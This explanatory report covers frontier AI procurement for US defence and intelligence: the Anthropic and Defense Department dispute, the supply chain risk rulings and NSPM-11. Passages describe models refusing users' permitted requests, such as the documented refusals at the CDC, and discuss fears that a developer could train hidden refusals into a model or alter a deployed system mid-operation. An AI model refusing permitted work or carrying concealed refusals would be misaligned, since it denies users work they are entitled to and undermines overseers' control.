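# Shared government and industry standards for frontier AI models in defence and intelligence

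## What would a shared standard cover, and why is one wanted?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, train these models on very large datasets and sell them for almost any work that involves language or code. Armed forces and intelligence services now buy them too. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, United States agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Many more staff use rival models to write memos and make slides.

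Each developer trains its model in its own way, writes its own rules for customers and negotiates its own agreement with the government. A shared standard would replace some or all of that with common requirements written by government and industry together. It could cover how the government may use a model, which tests a model must pass, how updates are handled, how models are protected against theft and tampering, and which incidents a developer must report.

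### How a model reaches an analyst

Five parties are usually involved when an agency uses a frontier model. The developer trains the model and holds its weights, the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with a copy run the model. A cloud host supplies servers that meet the government's security rules. An integrator builds the model into a working tool, the agency decides who may use the tool and on what data, and the user types the question. Some companies fill more than one role (Google trains Gemini and also runs a cloud), and some are invisible to the user. Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that Claude ran on classified networks inside Maven, a toolkit from the software company Palantir. An officer using Maven could therefore depend on Anthropic's model while seeing only Palantir's screens.

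There are several such routes. The CDAO (2025), the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, offered models to combatant commands through a workspace that runs on a product called Ask Sage, and to the wider department inside Maven and a data platform called Advana. (The department has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.)

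The CDAO's July 2025 announcement was mainly about money. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a contract worth up to $200 million to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's award was a prototype "other transaction" agreement. Most ordinary procurement rules do not apply to that type of deal, so more of the terms are left to negotiation.

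Most military users access these models through GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI, which opened in December 2025 with only Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials had also promised Claude, but it was not added because of a dispute between Anthropic and the department over contractual limits on its use.

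Officials have given conflicting figures for how many people use the GenAI.mil portal. The latest figure, reported on 24 September, is more than 2 million in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Two days earlier James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, had said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had ever used it, and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged in, so either one figure is out of date or the two count different things. Mazol's seems to be the outdated one, since the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had already given 1.7 million at the end of June (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The claims about daily use are even less reliable. In June Emil Michael,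 the department's chief technology officer, said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), which is three times Mazol's later estimate. Michael and Mazol both put the number of AI users before the launch at about 80,000, so growth has been very fast on any of these counts.

Classified use began earlier and is harder to measure. Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX (the home of xAI's Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department approved their products for "lawful operational use" at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified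 systems. Breaking Defense found that some of the companies were still finalising details that day, and the department did not say when the models would arrive.

### One request, six layers

Suppose an analyst pastes forty intercepted messages into a frontier model and asks for a one-page summary. The messages mention explosives and name a dozen people. Six layers affect the response: the model's training, the safeguards around it, the developer's usage policy, the contract, the agency's configuration and the analyst's instructions.

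In training, a developer rewards some answers and discourages others, often following a written specification of how the model should behave. Two models that are both working as intended can therefore handle the same messages differently. One might summarise them without comment, while another, from a company that gives more weight to individual privacy or to caution about weapons, might leave out the names, add warnings or refuse.

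Safeguards are the technical measures that limit what a model will do. Some are trained into the model, while others sit outside it, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect what goes in and what comes out. A classifier may block an analyst's summary of a suspect's messages because the messages describe a bomb, without distinguishing the suspect's words from the analyst's purpose. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment for the Defense Department with a "safety stack" that OpenAI runs, including classifiers that it updates. Under such an arrangement, the same request could be allowed one day and blocked another, even though the agency had changed nothing.

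The usage policy sets the developer's rules for customers and may forbid surveillance altogether, but the contract can override it. OpenAI's contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", and Google also accepts any lawful government purpose, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. However, CDO Magazine reported that OpenAI's terms exclude intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) unless they sign a separate contract. An Army analyst might therefore send the forty messages under the existing agreement while an NSA analyst, whose agency is also part of the Defense Department, could not.

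Two models could behave differently even if their contracts had identical wording. An any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits, overrides the usage policy, but it does not retrain the model or switch off a classifier. OpenAI states that it is not supplying "guardrails off" models. A standard that covered only contract language would therefore not solve the analyst's problem.

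The customer controls the last two layers. In the first, an agency can give the model standing instructions and choose which documents it may consult. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against cached Google search results by default, and that some service members worried this could corrupt their data. On a classified system, the same default would mix outside material into a summary of evidence. The second layer is the analyst's wording, since "summarise these" and "list every threat and who made it" are different tasks. Users of GenAI.mil have also built more than 100,000 custom agents, each with its own instructions.

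### Standard, policy, clause, authorization

People in this debate use the word "standard" loosely for four different instruments. A technical standard is a written method or threshold, such as a test procedure with a pass mark. It binds nobody until someone with authority adopts it. An agency policy binds officials in what they may buy and how they may use it. A contract clause binds only the developer that signed it. An authorization to operate is an official's decision that a particular system may run on a particular network.

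A technical standard for advance notice of model updates, for example, could define how large a change must be to count as an update. Without that definition, each developer would decide for itself. A policy could forbid offices to buy a model unless the developer promises notice, but the developer would owe the agency that notice only if a contract clause made the promise binding. The official who authorised the system would decide whether the new version may stay on the network.

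Authorization is already fairly uniform across suppliers. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT have all cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for sensitive unclassified data, and that ChatGPT did so after months of security testing. The level covers whether an environment is fit to hold the data, but not what the model will do with them, so models with the same clearance could respond differently to the same delicate request.

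Under the Biden administration, frontier-model testing was voluntary and ran through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body; NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, makes assurance a term of the contract, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out. A contract term has more force than a voluntary test, but it applies to only one supplier, so two suppliers can end up with different terms.

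### Secure and predictable

Here, a secure model is one protected from theft, tampering and misuse. A predictable model behaves the same way under the same conditions, without unannounced changes or refusals. A model can have one quality without the other. An agency might run a frozen, predictable copy of a model whose weights a spy has already stolen. Or the weights might be safe, but the developer changes a classifier overnight and an analyst stops getting summaries.

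The official vocabulary only partly follows this division. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), "AI security" means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. Availability belongs on both sides of the division, because a model can become unavailable through an attack or because its developer withdraws it. The memorandum does not define "predictable". Its nearest term is reliability, the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", which raises the question of whose requirements apply. A model that declines to summarise intercepts may be doing what its developer requires but not what the agency requires. The memorandum separately defines robustness (holding up outside the intended conditions), steerability (shaping a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives) and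 controllability (monitoring the system and correcting it), and a standard would need a test for each.

### The case for common terms

One reason to want a shared standard is that a buyer choosing between Gemini and ChatGPT for a job needs results from the same test for both. *Agile AI Partnerships*, a report on AI adoption from Harvard's Belfer Center that drew on 152 interviews, lists a lack of standardisation and redundant testing among the common complaints. It proposes a grid that sorts uses by risk, similarity and testing status, so that one office can reuse another's results. The interviews show that people are annoyed, but not how much time reuse would save. The Center also suggests using results from low-risk applications to speed up the evaluation of riskier ones. That deserves suspicion, because filling in travel forms well is very little evidence that a model can handle intercepts.

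There is also demand inside the department. In an October 2026 Government Accountability Office report, described in The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, six of ten defence components said that shared resources and practices would help them apply the department's own principles for responsible AI. Without a shared minimum standard, testing may not happen at all. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, Heidy Khlaaf warns that some experimental and research contracts may not require evaluation or risk assessment. She wants independent assessment of the companies' claims.

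The argument defence officials press hardest is the need to be able to switch suppliers. Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the department has since signed up many, but that does not make them interchangeable. GenAI.mil's users had created 100,000 agents by April 2026, when Gemini was the only commercial model on the portal. Those agents might not work the same way on ChatGPT or Grok, so someone would have to test them. One defence official described the portal as "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". Common tests and interfaces would make it easier to leave a supplier.

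Another reason for a shared standard is the fear that developers will compete by weakening their terms. If an agency can choose among several good models, a developer that insists on restrictions may lose the work to one that does not. OpenAI (2026) claimed that other labs had reduced or removed their safety guardrails, and says it asked the government to offer every lab the same terms. This is weak evidence because the company was defending a deal that had reportedly led users to uninstall its app, but the incentive is plausible. The department would instead describe the danger as one supplier holding a veto over lawful missions. Both sides therefore have a reason to want a common minimum standard, but they disagree about what it should contain.

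### The case for separate bargains

Missions and models both vary. Vincent reports that the department wants several models on GenAI.mil so that it can match each one's strengths to specialised tasks. Stanley wants models that are "fit for purpose", partly because computing capacity is short and a smaller model costs less to run. A single set of requirements would be too strict for leave requests or too lenient for operational planning. A standard could set different requirements for different tiers of use, but there would be disagreement over which tier each use belongs in.

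A more serious objection is that a shared standard would slow adoption. The White House already blames slow adoption on "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, and even the present process runs late. OpenAI announced in mid-June that ChatGPT would reach GenAI.mil in July, but it arrived on the last day of August. Another layer of review could mean that staff always work with outdated models. But Michael himself said that "the rules were unclear" before December 2025, and gave this as a reason why so few people used AI. Clear rules that apply to every supplier might speed up adoption.

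Developers also claim the freedom to set different rules from one another. Anthropic told the department that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A company that has watched its own model fail may know this better than a committee does, and a uniform clause permitting such weapons would force it to accept that use or lose the customer. Uniform safeguards could also weaken security, because a single successful attack might work on every supplier that copied the same design. No developer's safeguards are an obvious template either, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. These are good reasons against uniform safeguards and permissions, but they are much weaker objections to uniform tests or notice of changes, because two developers can disagree about autonomous weapons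 and still publish results from the same evaluation.

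## What happened when each contract set its own terms?

The Defense Department worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years before objecting to them. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes that history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. The usage policy for these customers was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both bans in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

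### The demand for all lawful uses

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an any-lawful-use clause into every department contract for AI services, which meant Anthropic was now asking for an exemption from a standard term.

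Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exceptions in emails to Emil Michael between December and March. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things legislators never foresaw, so a promise to stay within the law is a weak limit. He also warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Harris and Cho note that Anthropic publicly called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. A more reliable model could remove the objection about weapons but would do little to address the one about surveillance.

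The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If he meant it, the two sides disagreed little about what the department would do with Claude in the near future, but they did disagree about who would decide the hard cases.

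Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December shows why this mattered to the department. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. In his view, this gave Anthropic "an approval role" in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy, and Michael is describing an offer to relax the rules. But a commander who needed an exception that night would still have to get the company's agreement, which is the department's best argument.

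Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, publicly refused the demand on 26 February.

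### From a deadline to two designations

Before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a military shipbuilder from using Claude in its payroll office. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this ban. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies, which had no part in the dispute, had also begun cutting off their use of Claude.

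On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defence procurement law, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

Michael set out the reasoning for the section 3252 designation in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the company's behaviour in the negotiations, including its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", had turned a manageable business dispute into an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

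Anthropic told the district court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts. So far, that forecast looks too pessimistic. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and the $200 million defence award was small by comparison. The companies that build on Claude may have had a harder time. Trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who had to re-engineer their products to keep defence work.

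### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. Only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to a FASCSA exclusion, so the company contested that designation there and brought its other claims before Judge Lin in California.

The two statutes define supply chain risk in similar terms. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. FASCSA defines it as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a covered product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

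Lin ruled first, in the district court, on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is directed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the department's distrust of the company. She also found no sign that officials had considered anything milder than exclusion, although the department could have stopped buying Claude under its ordinary procurement powers.

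Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Nobody in the department's records had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. Hegseth in his post and Michael in his memorandum had both complained about what the company had been saying. She found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment too, by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to reply beforehand. Harris and Cho report that Lin permanently blocked the section 3252 designation and the ban on commercial dealings. She did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

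Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the test is the effect on the product's function, so training Claude to decline certain tasks is enough. The majority agreed that section 3252 is narrower and that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent. The rulings are therefore compatible on the statutes, although it is odd that the same conduct by the company is a supply chain risk under one law and not under the other.

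### The majority's evidence

The majority's factual case was weaker than its reading of the word "manipulate". Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The best-documented refusals were in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. The district court found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem once it knew, and that nothing in the record suggested the agency was unhappy with the result. Scientists have a real complaint about predictability when a model their agency has bought won't answer them, but these refusals are poor evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

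The majority also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation then under way. Accounts differ. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Anthropic had said an operation would violate its terms. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing the company did to stop it. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Even if the milder account is correct, officials had some reason to wonder who would interpret the contract next time.

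The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training.

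Lin's undisputed facts considerably reduce that risk. A deployed Claude model is static, a new version means replacing the whole model, and the department and its contractors test each version before they approve it. Other developers' systems may work differently. The remaining risk is that Anthropic trains a hidden refusal into a future model and testing misses it, which could happen with any developer's model.

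The judges' questions at the May hearing had the same problem. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both were right to worry, but models from the companies that replaced Anthropic are unpredictable too, which is a reason to test every supplier's model.

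### Where the courts really conflict

The two courts reached incompatible conclusions on the First Amendment. They also drew different conclusions from the department's continued efforts to reach a deal while Amodei was publicly criticising its position. The D.C. Circuit majority took this as a sign that officials did not mind the speech and acted only when Anthropic refused a term they considered essential. Lin took it as a sign that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

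The two inferences are plausible and compatible. If both are correct, the designation was mainly a way to win a contract dispute, which FASCSA allows on the majority's reading. But Lin's finding of retaliation had other support, especially the words Trump, Hegseth and Michael used. The majority's view that there was no causal connection is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that lists press statements among the reasons for the designation.

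The courts also differed on procedure. The majority accepted notice after the event because the matter was urgent and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the rupture. National Law Review reports that the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of reviewing each system that used Claude. The majority also doubted that the label had done much harm, since the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion.

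Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "or otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". In her view, Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk quotes her description of the choice a contractor faces under the majority's rule: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

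Contract lawyers have since tried to work out how broadly that rule applies. National Law Review suggests that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying its bills could "deny" access under the statute, and that any company able to push updates could "manipulate" its product. These cases are hypothetical, and an agency head would still have to find that no less intrusive measure would work, though that requirement did little to help Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

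### The request for a rehearing

Michael welcomed the ruling, writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Such petitions rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers this one more likely to succeed than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

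Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition in a brief of 20 October, according to MeriTalk. They include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. The group served under presidents of both parties, though these three held those posts under Democrats. They argue that Hegseth announced his decision and then looked for reasons. They say a proper determination would have identified a specific threat, weighed the consequences and considered alternatives before anyone acted. The formal determination came four days after Hegseth's post, which supports their argument.

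The former officials also argue that exclusion deprives the government of useful technology, citing Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, seems to agree. Lin cited news reports from around April that the agency had begun deploying Mythos.

In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing. The September ruling therefore stood, and the department could keep removing Claude from its systems. The exclusion's exact reach was unclear. In October Steptoe noted that the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do before the ban can apply broadly. Steptoe also thought some of the department's instructions to contractors might exceed what FASCSA allows. National Law Review's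 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* nevertheless advises contractors to treat the ban as an active requirement.

### What the other companies agreed to

While the courts deliberated, the department signed up other suppliers for its classified networks. The department listed eight companies in the agreements of 1 May, but early reports named seven; the Greek newspaper To Vima, for example, left out Oracle. The table compares the known terms with those Anthropic had before the break. OpenAI's terms come mostly from its own account of its agreement, and Google's from TechRadar. "Not stated" means that neither the department's announcement nor these accounts give a term.

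| Supplier | Permitted uses | Stated limits | Who controls safeguards | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Includes foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trains them in before delivery and cannot intervene afterwards | Partner platforms, including on classified networks |
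| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate contract | OpenAI, which runs and updates its own classifiers | Cloud only; Impact Levels 6 and 7 |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not stated | Not stated | Impact Levels 6 and 7 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | All lawful uses | Not stated | Not stated | Impact Levels 6 and 7 |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Lawful operational use | Not stated | Not stated | Impact Levels 6 and 7 |
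| NVIDIA, Reflection | Lawful operational use | Not stated | Not stated, but both offer open models that users can adapt | Impact Levels 6 and 7 |

The companies with gaps under "stated limits" may still have limits. To Vima reports that many of them have said the military will not use their tools for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department replies that it does not intend to do either and that companies should trust it to use AI responsibly. A company's assurance might be a binding contract term, a description of existing law or only a hope, and outsiders would need to see the contract to know which. If it is binding, the company has obtained something close to what Anthropic wanted.

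Judging by the column on safeguards, OpenAI seems to have more means of interfering in the middle of an operation than Anthropic did, which is awkward for the department if it fears such interference. OpenAI can update its classifiers in service, and Anthropic had nothing like them on Claude Gov. The district court found that Anthropic's monitoring tool could not block anything and could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The department could answer that OpenAI accepted its terms and has no reason to interfere. But that answer relies on a supplier's motives, and the majority upheld Anthropic's exclusion on the ground that motives do not matter.

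Open models would reduce this dependence, because the department could hold the weights itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that such models often suit national security better because users can fully understand them and adapt them easily. He has an interest in the matter, and he overstates how well users can understand the models. Someone who holds a model's weights can inspect and retrain it, but may still be unable to explain why it refused a request.

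### Two readings of the bargaining

The department's supporters objected to a supplier having any say over lawful missions. Thayer (2026), who had also filed a brief on the department's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. On this view the bargaining worked, because one company refused the department's terms but eight others had agreements for classified networks nine weeks after the break. The supporters think the mistake was to let Anthropic's restrictions into defence systems, and that an any-lawful-use clause in every contract prevents a repeat.

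Anthropic's supporters doubt that this was bargaining, because one party could declare the other a national security threat. The former officials wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". In California, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The companies that signed in May had seen what happened to Anthropic, so their signatures are weak evidence that they thought the terms wise. But OpenAI and SpaceX may have agreed with the department, so the signatures are not evidence of coercion either.

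Whichever reading is right, a contract can settle in advance much of what the judges argued over. The parties could have agreed which version of a model an agency would run, how quickly the developer had to fix an unwanted refusal, and whom an officer should ask when the terms were unclear. Without shared rules on these points, the CDC's blocked prompts and one executive's remark to a vendor became evidence in a national security case. The two exceptions would have been much harder to settle this way, because the department would leave them out of a common standard and Anthropic would include them. The parties would first have to agree on who decides.

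## What do United States rules now require of agencies and developers?

President Trump issued the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, while both of Anthropic's lawsuits were pending. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to buy advanced commercial models quickly, from several suppliers, on terms that leave the government in control. It also rescinds NSM-25, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject.

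NSPM-11 binds agencies, and it affects developers only through the contracts they sign. Nobody can sue to enforce it, because its closing provisions create no rights for a company, a service member or anyone else. Much of its substance depends on documents it orders officials to write later. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's framework into contract requirements, and advises suppliers to watch for them.

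### Adoption, adaptation, assurance, accountability

The policy has four "pillars". Under the adoption pillar, agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available without delay. The memorandum does not identify these barriers, so officials could disagree about whether ChatGPT's months of security testing were an unnecessary barrier or the minimum required.

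Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source technology to the job. Where a commercial product would be unsuitable for security or mission reasons, an agency may customise one or build its own, and should share the result with other agencies where possible. This complicates any common standard because a model that an agency has retrained differs from the one its developer tested. NSPM-11 does not settle who must test the retrained model.

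The assurance pillar comes closest to a standard. It requires every AI technology that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within law and government policy. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Testing must cover security, reliability and interoperability. The memorandum does not define interoperability, which matters most to an agency that wants to change suppliers.

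The accountability rules bar the national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible for compliance at every level. They can reasonably answer for how their staff use a model, but they have much less control over how it behaves. For example, a commander can decide whether to rely on a summary of intercepts, but may be unable to find out why the model left out a name.

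NSPM-11 defines technical terms, such as reliability and steerability, as well as several terms that set the scope of its rules. The "national security enterprise" includes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. "AI" has its general statutory meaning, so it includes an old program that spots vehicles in photographs as well as Gemini. The "AI technology stack" runs from chips and servers to finished applications, so the security provisions also cover cloud hosts and integrators.

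The rules define the "chain of command" as a succession of individuals who exercise authority towards a lawful objective, so a company cannot be part of it. This addresses Emil Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. "AI incident response" covers attacks, malfunctions, degraded performance and lost or spilled data. It does not cover an official using a properly working model to track someone illegally, so any duty to report that abuse would have to come from other rules.

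NSPM-11 does not define "ideological bias", "materially modify" or "pattern of conduct". The last term matters most to suppliers, because they can lose their contracts over it.

### Losing a contract over a "pattern of conduct"

Agency heads must terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy in the four pillars. The Defense Secretary does this for defence systems, the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems, and other agency heads for their own national security systems. The duty also covers subcontracts, so an agency that used a banned developer's model through Palantir would have to deal with that arrangement too. The memorandum sets no deadline for the termination duty, although Small Wars Journal (2026) lists it among the tasks due within 90 days.

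It is unclear what a company must do for this to apply to it. The pillars are mostly instructions to agencies, such as speeding up adoption at the NSA, which a developer cannot breach. A developer could, however, breach the pillars by keeping a means of switching off a deployed model, or by selling one that an official considers ideologically biased. The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal would not be enough.

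The Council on Foreign Relations summarises the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, but it is unclear from the text whether insisting on a usage policy would count. NSPM-11 does not require a clause permitting any lawful use, although Hegseth had already ordered one for his own department. Its closest wording is against a company having the "capability to prevent use" of a system. A contractual restriction is a legal right, which may or may not also be a capability, but an official who wanted to drop a restrictive supplier could probably argue that it is.

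NSPM-11 allows the government to terminate a contract for convenience or for default. Termination for convenience requires no fault by the supplier, and the government normally pays for work already done. If the government terminates for default, it claims that the supplier failed to perform, which can leave the company liable for the cost of a replacement. The memorandum gives no guidance on which to use when a developer has delivered a working model but refused a new contract term.

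Termination is a much narrower penalty than the one Hegseth announced in February. It ends a company's work for the agency but leaves its commercial business alone. In that respect, it resembles the milder course that Judge Rita Lin later found the department had neglected. But NSPM-11 does not require a written finding or give the company a right to reply before termination, so the company would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

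Agencies may grant waivers of up to one year where they need a company for national security reasons, such as urgent operations, test arrangements, sharing threat intelligence or other mission-critical work. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not list Congress as a recipient, and it neither permits nor forbids a second waiver when the first expires. A one-year waiver may outlast a frontier model, which its developer may replace within months, but it is short for a military system built around one.

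Breaking Defense read the termination clause as aimed at Anthropic, and the waiver as a way for the NSA to keep using the company's Mythos model. NSPM-11 names no company, but the timing makes this the obvious reading. An agency relying on such a waiver would have to build its work on a tool it might lose within the year.

### Eleven tasks with deadlines

The memorandum gives officials 90 or 120 days to complete eleven tasks. If a task is marked "unconfirmed" in the table, officials may have finished it, publicly or privately, or may be late.

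| Task | Who owes it | Due in 2026 | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense Secretary | 3 September | Pending on 24 July; no reissued directive found |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | CNSS and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 3 September | Unconfirmed |
| Classified annex | No official named | 3 September | Unconfirmed; contents secret |
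| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and OMB director | 3 September | Unconfirmed |
| Review of procurement, to bring in models from several suppliers faster | Defense Secretary, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units | 3 October | Unconfirmed |
| Partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI | Defense and Energy Secretaries, Director of National Intelligence and NSA director | 3 October | Unconfirmed |
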